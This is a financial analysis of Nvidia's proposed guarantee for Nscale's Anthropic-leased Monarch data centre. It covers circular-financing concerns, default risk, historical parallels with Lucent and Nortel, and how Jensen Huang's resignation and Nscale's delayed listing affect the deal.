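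In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $60.1bn of data centre products to the largest cloud companies and $47.5bn to a second group of AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to the second group almost tripled in a year. Total data centre sales rose by 110%, which implies that sales to the largest cloud companies grew by about 71%. The second group is much broader than neoclouds, but Nvidia clearly cares about neoclouds. It has a team, co-led by Huang's son-in-law Nico Caprez, that helps them find sites with available power, 龙 reports.

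Nvidia also has about $3.5bn at stake in Nscale, which would lose its largest customer if the Anthropic deal collapsed. A guarantee that saved the deal would protect that investment, though it would add to Nvidia's losses if Nscale failed anyway.

### Anthropic's other suppliers

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so Nvidia has to compete for its business. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10bn in Anthropic, which committed to using up to one gigawatt of Nvidia-based computing. The first Monarch building would have almost half that capacity.

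Nvidia's rivals already use their credit to support Anthropic's suppliers. The research group Epoch AI identified nearly $50bn of debt behind a plan for Anthropic to use more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. About $35bn of it pays for the TPU systems, and Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, will conditionally support much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2bn of loans pays for 1.43 gigawatts of data centres that Fluidstack will rent. Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying.

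The building loans come to about $10.6bn per gigawatt. At that rate, the Monarch building would need $4.9bn, close to the estimated $5.5bn guarantee from Nvidia. If Nvidia let the Nscale project fail, Anthropic could replace the missing capacity with Google's chips, at a site backed by Google's credit.

### What would Nvidia earn from the building?

Filling the first building with chips would cost about $16bn, based on the Monarch planning documents. Nvidia expects $150bn to $200bn in sales from 4.25 gigawatts at the Ohio campus, and the top of that range would mean about $21.6bn for 460 megawatts.

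Nvidia expects to keep 72% to 73% of its revenue as gross profit in the financial year when most of the chips would ship, according to Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*. A rough estimate at 72.5% looks like this:

| | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sales | $16bn | $21.6bn |
| Gross profit | $11.6bn | $15.7bn |
| Gross profit as a multiple of a $5.5bn guarantee | 2.1 | 2.9 |
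| Gross profit as a multiple of an $8.2bn guarantee | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The larger guarantee would include the building's share of the power plant. Gross profit leaves out research, salaries and tax, and some of the $16bn may go to other equipment makers. Even so, it seems Nvidia would make money overall if it sold the chips and then had to pay the whole guarantee.

That calculation overstates Nvidia's gain from the deal, because Nvidia could probably sell many of the same chips to someone else. In August, Huang said demand was growing much faster than Nvidia could supply. If the shortage lasts until late 2027, the guarantee will mostly change who gets the chips, and only a small part of the $11.6bn will be extra profit.

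Timing matters as well. Nscale is most likely to need the guarantee during construction, before it has bought the chips, and Nvidia would then pay without having earned anything. If p is the chance of that happening, and Nvidia has to pay the full $5.5bn, it breaks even when:

p × $5.5bn = (1 − p) × extra gross profit

If all $11.6bn is extra, Nvidia breaks even at a 68% chance of failure. If only a tenth of it is extra, Nvidia breaks even at 17%, and a risk that high seems plausible for a young company building its first large power station. Nvidia would rarely have to pay the full amount, since even an unfinished site would sell for something. But the guarantee is a much closer call than it looks from the table, and Nvidia's wish to keep Anthropic using its chips probably matters more than the profit on this one building.

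### The charge of circular financing

Critics use the term "circular financing" for deals in which a supplier's money or credit returns to it as sales. In July, when the Wall Street Journal reported Nvidia's talks about OpenAI's Ohio campus, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, wrote "around and around we go", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia in talks to backstop $250bn of OpenAI’s data-centre financing*.

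Monarch would have a similar loop. Nvidia invests in Nscale and would guarantee the building, which would help Nscale borrow enough to buy about $16bn of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic, which would rent the chips, and Anthropic's payments should repay Nscale's lenders.

The guaranteed loan would mostly pay builders, so Nvidia would not simply be buying its own chips. The critics' more serious point is that other investors take Nvidia's rising revenue as evidence that the world needs more data centres, and pay for more of them. Some of that revenue exists only because Nvidia lent its credit to the buyer, and nobody outside the company can tell how much. Bloomberg reported in July that critics feared demand was being artificially inflated, and that investors worried about companies building more capacity than AI services would need (The Star's *Nvidia Corp explores support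 for OpenAI*).

If demand does turn out to be overstated, Nvidia would have to pay on its guarantees just as its own sales were falling. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. Some invented numbers show how easy it is to underestimate:

| | Healthy market | Slump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of this market | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that Nscale defaults in it | 2% | 30% |
| Nvidia's payment after a default | $0.5bn | $3bn |

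Nvidia's expected loss is $188m, of which $8m comes from the healthy market and $180m from the slump. Multiplying the average chance of default, 7.6%, by the average payment, $1bn, gives only $76m. That is too low because it treats the two as unrelated, when a slump makes a default more likely and also cuts the price of the building.

Nvidia's other guarantees would come under pressure in the same slump, because its customers are all in the same business. Nvidia therefore can't spread its risk the way a home insurer does, by covering thousands of houses that rarely all burn down at once.

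### Nvidia's answers

Kress told investors in August that Nvidia knew some people would call its support circular financing, but said "we see it differently", Gerut reported. In her view, AI developers have customers and fast-growing usage, and only a shortage of computing power holds them back.

Anthropic would pay up to $7.4bn a year for the first building, and people and companies outside the financing loop pay Anthropic to use Claude. That is a good answer to the claim that the demand is fake. But Anthropic has also raised a lot of money from investors, including Nvidia, so its payments to Nscale might not all come from customers. And however healthy Anthropic's business is, its rent cannot save the project if Nscale fails to finish the building.

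Kress also said that independent lenders still judge every deal on its own merits, and that Nvidia isn't making loans. She was talking about Nvidia's promises to pay for a minimum share of a neocloud's capacity, but the argument would apply to Monarch too. It is only partly convincing, because although lenders would still bear some of the risk, Nvidia would be offering the guarantee because they might refuse to lend without it. If they then agreed, it would be more because of Nvidia's credit than because of the project's merits.

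Kress expected AI labs to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next financial year, which would be over $170bn on Gerut's estimate of total revenue. Kress said that if a lab cut its plans, other customers could use the same systems. That should be true during a shortage, but in a slump those customers would probably have more chips than they needed.

Nvidia's **profit** is the best evidence that it could pay. It earned $65.3bn in the quarter to 25 October, a rate that would cover a $5.5bn guarantee in eight days and the $118bn maximum for all its guarantees in less than six months.

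But Nvidia earned those profits in a boom, and it has made other promises that would be hard to keep in a slump. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279bn to $390bn in three months, according to secwatch.observer. If chip sales fell by half, Nvidia could owe money for memory and manufacturing it no longer needed while lenders were calling on its guarantees. The Nscale guarantee would be a small part of the total it owed.

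Nvidia also argues that its risk is limited. The Ohio contract supports this, since it has a cap and covers only finished buildings, but no report about Monarch mentions a limit on what Nvidia might have to spend on construction.

### Could Nvidia find another tenant?

Power and land are scarce, so a finished data centre should be worth something to somebody. *KEEP THE “INFRA” IN AI INFRA* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, argues that sites with power can keep their value even when the chips need replacing. Developers in the United States face an ageing grid and local opposition, according to Euronext, and more than 500 American jurisdictions ban or restrict data centres (The Next Web).

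A new tenant that brought its own chips would also pay far less than Anthropic, whose price of up to $16.2m per megawatt covers chips and the service of running them. Repaying $5.5bn over 15 years at 6.5% interest would cost about $585m a year, or $1.3m per megawatt. Including the building's share of the power plant would raise that to about $1.9m. Rent on the building could therefore fall far below what Nscale had hoped for and still repay the guaranteed debt.

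The site's history is less encouraging. Microsoft and Google both turned down the capacity before Anthropic took it, even though computing power was scarce. Few other companies could use 460 megawatts.

The site's rural West Virginia location matters less than it would for an ordinary data centre, because a company can train a model almost anywhere with enough power and a fast network connection. Some services for users, though, work better closer to cities.

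The private power plant is a bigger problem. With no grid connection, the tenant would depend entirely on Monarch's generators and gas supply, and would want to know who would run them after Nscale failed, and at what price. If the building were empty, the power plant would have no customer, whereas a plant on the grid could sell its electricity elsewhere. Connecting Monarch to the grid later could take years.

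The large cloud companies are the most able to rent the whole building, but they might want to fill it with their own chips. Nvidia would then have to choose between taking a bigger loss on its guarantee and letting a rival's chips fill the building.

Re-letting would probably work well if Nscale ran out of money while demand was still strong. But if Nscale failed because there were too many data centres, a remote site with its own gas plant would be one of the harder ones to fill.

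### Lucent and Nortel

The usual comparison is with Lucent and Nortel, which made telephone and internet equipment. In the late 1990s, both lent young phone companies money to buy their products. When the phone companies failed, Lucent and Nortel lost both the customers and the money they had lent them.

| Company | Year | Revenue | Support promised to customers | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
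| Lucent | To September 2000 | $33.8bn | $8.1bn | 24% |
| Nortel | 2000 | $30.3bn | About $3.1bn | 10% |
| Nvidia | To January 2027 | About $410bn | $118bn | 29% |

The figures for Lucent and Nortel include loans they had promised but not yet paid out. Nvidia's revenue is implied by its August forecast, and its support is the maximum under its guarantees in October. Adding the $36bn it has promised to spend on neoclouds' capacity would raise its support to 38% of revenue. Nvidia has therefore promised more, relative to sales, than either company had.

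Lucent's best-known failure was Winstar, which provided phone and internet connections by radio. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2bn. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend about $90m more, and Winstar went bankrupt within weeks, owing Lucent some $700m. Winstar had listed assets of about $5bn, but another phone company, IDT, bought most of the business that December for $42.5m. That gap should alarm anyone promising a minimum value for a building, even though a powered site has more uses than a half-finished radio network.

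Lucent set aside about $2.2bn in 2001 for loans and bills that it didn't expect customers to pay, but its lost sales were much more expensive. Annual revenue from the businesses it kept fell by more than half, or over $15bn, in two years, and Nortel's fell by more than 60%. Similarly, paying $5.5bn for Monarch would hurt Nvidia far less than finding out that a large share of its customers had never needed so many chips.

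Nvidia differs most from Lucent in its profits. Lucent earned about $1.2bn in the year to September 2000 and had promised customers financing worth nearly seven times that. It also had to provide cash for its loans upfront, while Nvidia would pay on a guarantee only if the borrower failed to repay.

Demand is different too. Phone companies laid far more fibre than anyone was using, whereas in 2026 AI developers were renting nearly all the chips they could get. But the fibre stayed useful for decades, and internet companies later bought it cheaply. Many of today's GPUs will be obsolete within a few years, so a glut of chips would leave less to salvage.

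### Investors' reaction and the Bank of England's warning

Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* reports that Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% on the morning of Monday 27 July, after the first reports about the Ohio guarantee. The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt had its largest intraday rise since that insurance began trading actively the previous November.

Investors buy this insurance through credit default swaps. The buyer pays a yearly fee and receives compensation if the company defaults. According to Gerut, Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial wrote that the fee for five years of cover on Nvidia rose from 40 to 82 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Insuring $10m of Nvidia's debt would have cost $82,000 a year instead of $40,000.

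If investors expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, a fee of 82 basis points would imply about a 1.4% chance of default each year, up from 0.7%. Both figures are probably too high, because sellers of insurance also want a profit. Investors still considered Nvidia very safe, but less safe than before.

Birmingham put the fall in Nvidia's market value at $250bn, as much as the entire proposed guarantee. Investors are very unlikely to have expected Nvidia to lose the full guarantee. Birmingham attributed the fall to weaker confidence in demand for chips, since OpenAI's need for so much help to buy them suggested the market might be weaker than it looked. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence were more optimistic, The Star reported. They thought Nvidia's support would ease fears that lenders would not finance the next round of data centres, and would be good for neoclouds.

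These reactions only roughly indicate how investors would respond to the Nscale guarantee, which would be about a fiftieth of the size first reported for Ohio. But investors might worry more, per dollar guaranteed, about a supplier that guarantees an unfinished building than about one that waits until the building opens.

Central bankers were worried about the same links between companies. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). The committee put the possible exposure of six large companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle, at just over $4 trillion. This figure counts debt, leases, guarantees and other commitments, and is not a forecast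 of losses. Nvidia is not one of the six, so its guarantees would add to that total.

The Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to sell more than $305bn of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). An insurer might own some of those bonds, some of Nvidia's and a share of a loan Nvidia had guaranteed, and so appear diversified, but a fall in demand for AI could hurt all those borrowers.

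Monarch would be a small example of the opacity the Bank described, because in late November investors still knew the form of the proposed guarantee only from unnamed sources.

### Who would lose?

Suppose Nscale ran out of money in the middle of 2027, with the building half-finished and the chips not yet delivered.

**Nscale's shareholders** would lose first. They might have to provide about $6bn of the project's cost, and lenders often require the owner to spend its own money first, so much of it could be gone by the time the project failed. A separate project company should stop the Monarch lenders from seizing Nscale's other data centres, unless Nscale itself had guaranteed the loan. Nscale's shares would probably still fall sharply, because it would have lost its largest customer. Aker, Dell and Nokia would share the loss with anyone who had bought shares in the planned stock market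 listing.

**Lenders** who had financed the building could sell the site and claim on Nvidia's guarantee. In the earlier worked example, they lost between $0.5bn and $1.1bn of a $5.5bn loan. Lenders financing the chips would have lent little or nothing, because they usually pay out only as hardware arrives.

A failure two years after opening would hurt the chip lenders more, because the reported guarantee does not cover chips. Suppose they had lent $12.8bn, 80% of the chips' price, for Nscale to repay evenly over six years. After two years, Nscale would still owe them about $8.5bn. If the used chips were worth 40% of their original price, selling them would raise $6.4bn and leave a loss of $2.1bn. Removing the chips would also empty the building, which the other lenders would want to avoid. Both groups would probably do better by finding a new operator and keeping Anthropic as the customer.

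**Nvidia** could lose the guaranteed amount and most of what it has already put into Nscale, a total of about $9bn if the $5.5bn estimate is right. It earned that much in less than two weeks in the autumn of 2026. If the guarantee had no cap, Nvidia could also owe money for unfinished construction. It could still sell Nscale's chips to another customer in a strong market, but in a slump its chips would compete with used ones from failed neoclouds, and the lost sales could cost it far more than the guarantee.

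**Anthropic** would lose little money directly, but it would have to replace 460 megawatts at short notice. If the same computing power cost 20% more elsewhere, Anthropic would pay about $1.5bn more a year, on top of any business it lost while waiting. In a slump, it might find cheaper computing power and be better off leaving.

Anthropic would be much worse off if its own finances caused the default. Nscale would then have a finished building and no rent, and its lenders could turn to Nvidia for any shortfall in the building's value. Nvidia's investment in Anthropic would lose value at the same time.

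## Has the guarantee been signed, and what did Huang's resignation change?

Nvidia had apparently not signed the guarantee by 4 December 2026, five weeks after the talks became public. There was also no news of a construction loan for the Anthropic building or of a breakdown in the negotiations. The latest reports leave the main pieces of the deal here:

| | Last reported status | Date of report |
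| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's guarantee | In talks, unsigned | 31 October |
| Nvidia's investment in Firmus | Not yet settled | Mid-November |
| Money for the Anthropic building | At least $30bn still to raise | 4 December |
| Anthropic's contract | Unchanged, at up to $44.6bn | 4 December |
| Nscale's stock market listing | Delayed to early 2027 | 4 December |

The best evidence that the guarantee was still unsigned is indirect. Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Nscale still had to raise at least $30bn, the same figure as in mid-November. The article does not mention a signing, which would have been the biggest news about that financing in months. The two companies could have signed without announcing it, since American rules limit what a company can say publicly while it prepares to sell shares. But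 a guarantee this large would be hard to keep quiet once banks started offering the debt to lenders.

Anthropic could still leave if Nscale missed the deadline for raising the money or the one for starting the service. Eastmoney gives neither deadline, so it is hard to judge whether Nscale had weeks or months left to raise the money.

### Huang's resignation

Huang resigned on Thursday 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, according to Revell (2026, *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO*). Four days earlier, Nvidia's board had said it would investigate his relationship with a technology executive whom American officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*). Nvidia gave no reason for his departure (Daily Pioneer,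 *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*), so the explanation comes from press reports.

Accounts also differ on how far Nvidia's shares fell at the opening. The Associated Press reported 14% and NBC News reported 12%, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). By midday the shares were down only about 4%.

The midday figure is more useful for Nscale. Nvidia was still very profitable and could pay on a guarantee as easily as the day before, but it was unclear whether it still wanted to give one.

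### Which promises bind Nvidia's next chief executive?

The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* attributes Nvidia's role as one of the most active backers of small cloud companies largely to Huang and his focus on keeping demand for its chips strong. According to Dina's summary of the article, venture investors and company founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals without him. They were guessing only hours or days after Nvidia changed its leader, but some had probably negotiated with the company and knew how much depended on Huang's approval.

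Nvidia has to keep its signed promises no matter who runs the company. It still has to cover Nscale's rent if Nscale defaults, and pay for the capacity it has promised to buy from other neoclouds. The guarantee for the Anthropic building was only under discussion, so Kress could delay, rewrite or drop it, probably without owing Nscale anything.

Nscale signed an agreement on 15 September to issue $2.1bn of unsecured convertible notes to a group of investors and, separately, $1bn of notes or non-voting shares to Nvidia, according to *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026). Nvidia's convertible investment was due to close on 16 November, four days after Huang left.

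(These terms may also explain why Nscale later put Nvidia's commitment at $2bn. If Nvidia was also taking $1bn of the notes in the $2.1bn group, both figures would be right.)

It is not clear whether the investment closed on time. If it did, that would be weak evidence of Kress's own views, because Nvidia had already agreed to it. A failure to close would be much stronger evidence, since Nvidia would be holding back money it had committed in writing.

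Nvidia also has little formal power over Nscale. 杨 reports that Nvidia's existing shares in the company carry no votes, and Rijo adds that Nvidia will be the only holder of Nscale's non-voting shares after the listing. Nscale's sites have opened late, but Nvidia cannot vote to replace the company's managers. If Kress wanted more control before risking billions on Nscale's building work, she would have to negotiate for it in the guarantee, for example by securing a right to approve the construction budget or to take over the site early.

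### What Kress has said and done

Kress has been Nvidia's finance chief since September 2013 and is keeping that job while serving as interim chief executive, Inquisitr reported. She therefore ran the company's finances when it gave its first guarantee to a neocloud, and in August she defended such support to investors.

The quarterly results Nvidia published the week after Huang resigned cover the period to 25 October, when he was still in charge and the Nscale talks were not yet public. The sharp rise they show in guarantees outside the Ohio campus looks like a strong commitment to neoclouds, but it predates Kress's decisions. The first quarter to include those decisions ends in January 2027, and Nvidia normally publishes that quarter's results in late February.

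In her more recent remarks that November about OpenAI's guarantee, she stressed the conditions that protect Nvidia. If she wanted similar protection at Monarch, she would probably try to remove or limit the reported promise to cover any construction payments Nscale misses. Nvidia would still support the building's value, but lenders would have much less protection against the risk that Nscale never finishes it.

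Kress may also hesitate because her position is temporary and a guarantee could bind her successor for years. The board is considering candidates from inside and outside Nvidia for the permanent job. It has also appointed its first chair, Harvey C. Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys. The board was already investigating Huang's conduct, so it might also look more closely at deals he had favoured.

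Kress still has reasons to go ahead. The guarantee would be much smaller than the one for Ohio, and if Nvidia refused it, it could lose a large customer and part of its investment in Nscale. A slower negotiation with stricter terms seems more likely than a refusal. But a long delay could be almost as bad for Nscale, because Anthropic's deadlines will still apply while Nvidia looks for a chief executive.

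### The talks with Firmus

Firmus, the Australian neocloud that abandoned its listing in October, was also waiting for Nvidia to decide whether to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. The Information reported in a mid-November headline that the Firmus and Nscale deals depended on Nvidia continuing to invest, which suggests that neither was complete. It is unclear what happened to the Firmus talks after that.

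Even an investment of just under $1bn would replace less than a fifth of the $5.5bn that Firmus had hoped to raise from the public. It would also be easier for Kress to approve than the Nscale guarantee, because Nvidia would know its maximum loss from the start and would receive shares in return. An investment would show that Nvidia was still willing to help neoclouds that stock market investors had turned down, but not that it was willing to take responsibility for an unfinished building.

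龙 reports that some industry executives think neoclouds will inevitably merge or be bought, and argues that Nvidia's support could decide which survive. If Nvidia becomes more cautious, it might concentrate its help on a few companies. Nscale would have a good case for being one of them because it has Anthropic as a customer.

### What Nscale told investors on 12 November

Nscale filed its amended prospectus on the day Huang resigned. Dina's account of the filing covers Nvidia's larger convertible investment but does not mention a guarantee for the Anthropic building. The omission is weak evidence about the talks, because companies are wary of describing unsigned deals in a prospectus. Shareholders could sue if they bought shares expecting a guarantee that never came.

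The September version warned investors that Nscale's heavy reliance on Nvidia's GPUs was a risk, 杨 reports. That warning concerns the supply of chips, as does the reminder that Nvidia has no duty to favour Nscale. Neither 杨 nor Dina mentions a warning that Nvidia might stop supporting Nscale's borrowing, which was the more immediate danger after Huang resigned.

Nscale also changed what it said about its cash in the filing. It had previously said its existing resources would last at least 12 months, according to Eastmoney, but in November it said it would need more financing in the next year. Its chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the listing is complete, people familiar with the matter said.

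The new statement weakens Nscale's position in the talks because Nvidia can also read the prospectus and knows that Nscale has few other potential guarantors.

### The listing moves to 2027

The first sign of a delay came two days before the resignation, when The Telegraph reported that executives were considering whether to pause the listing until the following year, according to Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and Nscale's amended filing on 12 November showed that it was at least updating its application.

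By early December the delay was much more definite. People familiar with the plans said Nscale was considering the first quarter of 2027, most likely March, though the date could still change and might be brought forward. The reports describe a postponement, and none mentions Nscale withdrawing its application.

Huang's departure cannot have caused the delay on its own, since Nscale was reportedly considering one before he left. Eastmoney attributes the delay to weaker confidence in AI infrastructure, and notes that shares in CoreWeave and the Dutch neocloud Nebius fell heavily in November. A second Eastmoney article, *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), adds that Nscale had run into construction problems in Britain, Norway and elsewhere.

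Nscale and investors also disagreed on the company's valuation. Nscale's managers had hoped for more than $30bn, while investors suggested $16bn to $19bn. To raise $3bn at the investors' valuations, Nscale would have to sell between 16% and 19% of the company, compared with 10% at $30bn.

The investors' range was only 10% to 30% above Nscale's March valuation of $14.6bn. They seem to have added little for the Anthropic contract, which Nscale signed after March, because the company could not yet finance the data centre. The fall in other neoclouds' shares must also explain part of the low price.

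A signed guarantee might narrow the gap, which would benefit Nvidia as a shareholder. If Nscale's valuation rose from $17.5bn, the middle of the investors' range, to $30bn, a 5% stake would gain about $625m. That is much less than Nvidia could lose on a $5.5bn guarantee, but it would be a useful addition to whatever fee Nscale paid.

One advantage of waiting until March is that American rules would by then require Nscale to include audited accounts for 2026, so investors could check its spending and debts instead of relying on preliminary figures. Investors would probably also have seen Nvidia's January-quarter results, with the first evidence of how Kress was treating neoclouds.

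### Can the building wait for the listing?

Anthropic's capacity is due to start becoming available in late 2027. If Nscale listed at the end of March, it would have nine months left in the year to finish the building, install the generators and get the chips running. It would have to start most of that work before receiving any money from the share sale.

The listing was supposed to bring in cash and give Nscale access to a wider range of lenders, according to people familiar with the matter. The listing's delay made Nvidia's guarantee more important to Nscale than it had been in October, and gave Nvidia more room to ask for a higher fee or a lower limit on its losses.

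Even with a guarantee, lenders might expect Nscale to put in about $6bn itself. The convertible financing would provide about half of that if all of it closed, but Nscale has other uses for the money. In July it agreed to buy Anyscale, a San Francisco software company, for $1.65bn, Yang reports. If Nscale has to pay much of that in cash, less than $2bn of the convertible money could be left for Monarch and Nscale's other projects.

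Rijo reports that Nscale's September prospectus assigned the proceeds of the listing to general corporate spending, including data centre projects. Nscale did not reserve the money for Anthropic's building, so lenders could ask it to commit cash to Monarch even after Nvidia had signed the guarantee. To raise that cash, Nscale might have to sell more shares privately before March, at a price closer to what investors had offered than to what its managers wanted, or ask Nvidia to invest in addition to guaranteeing the debt.
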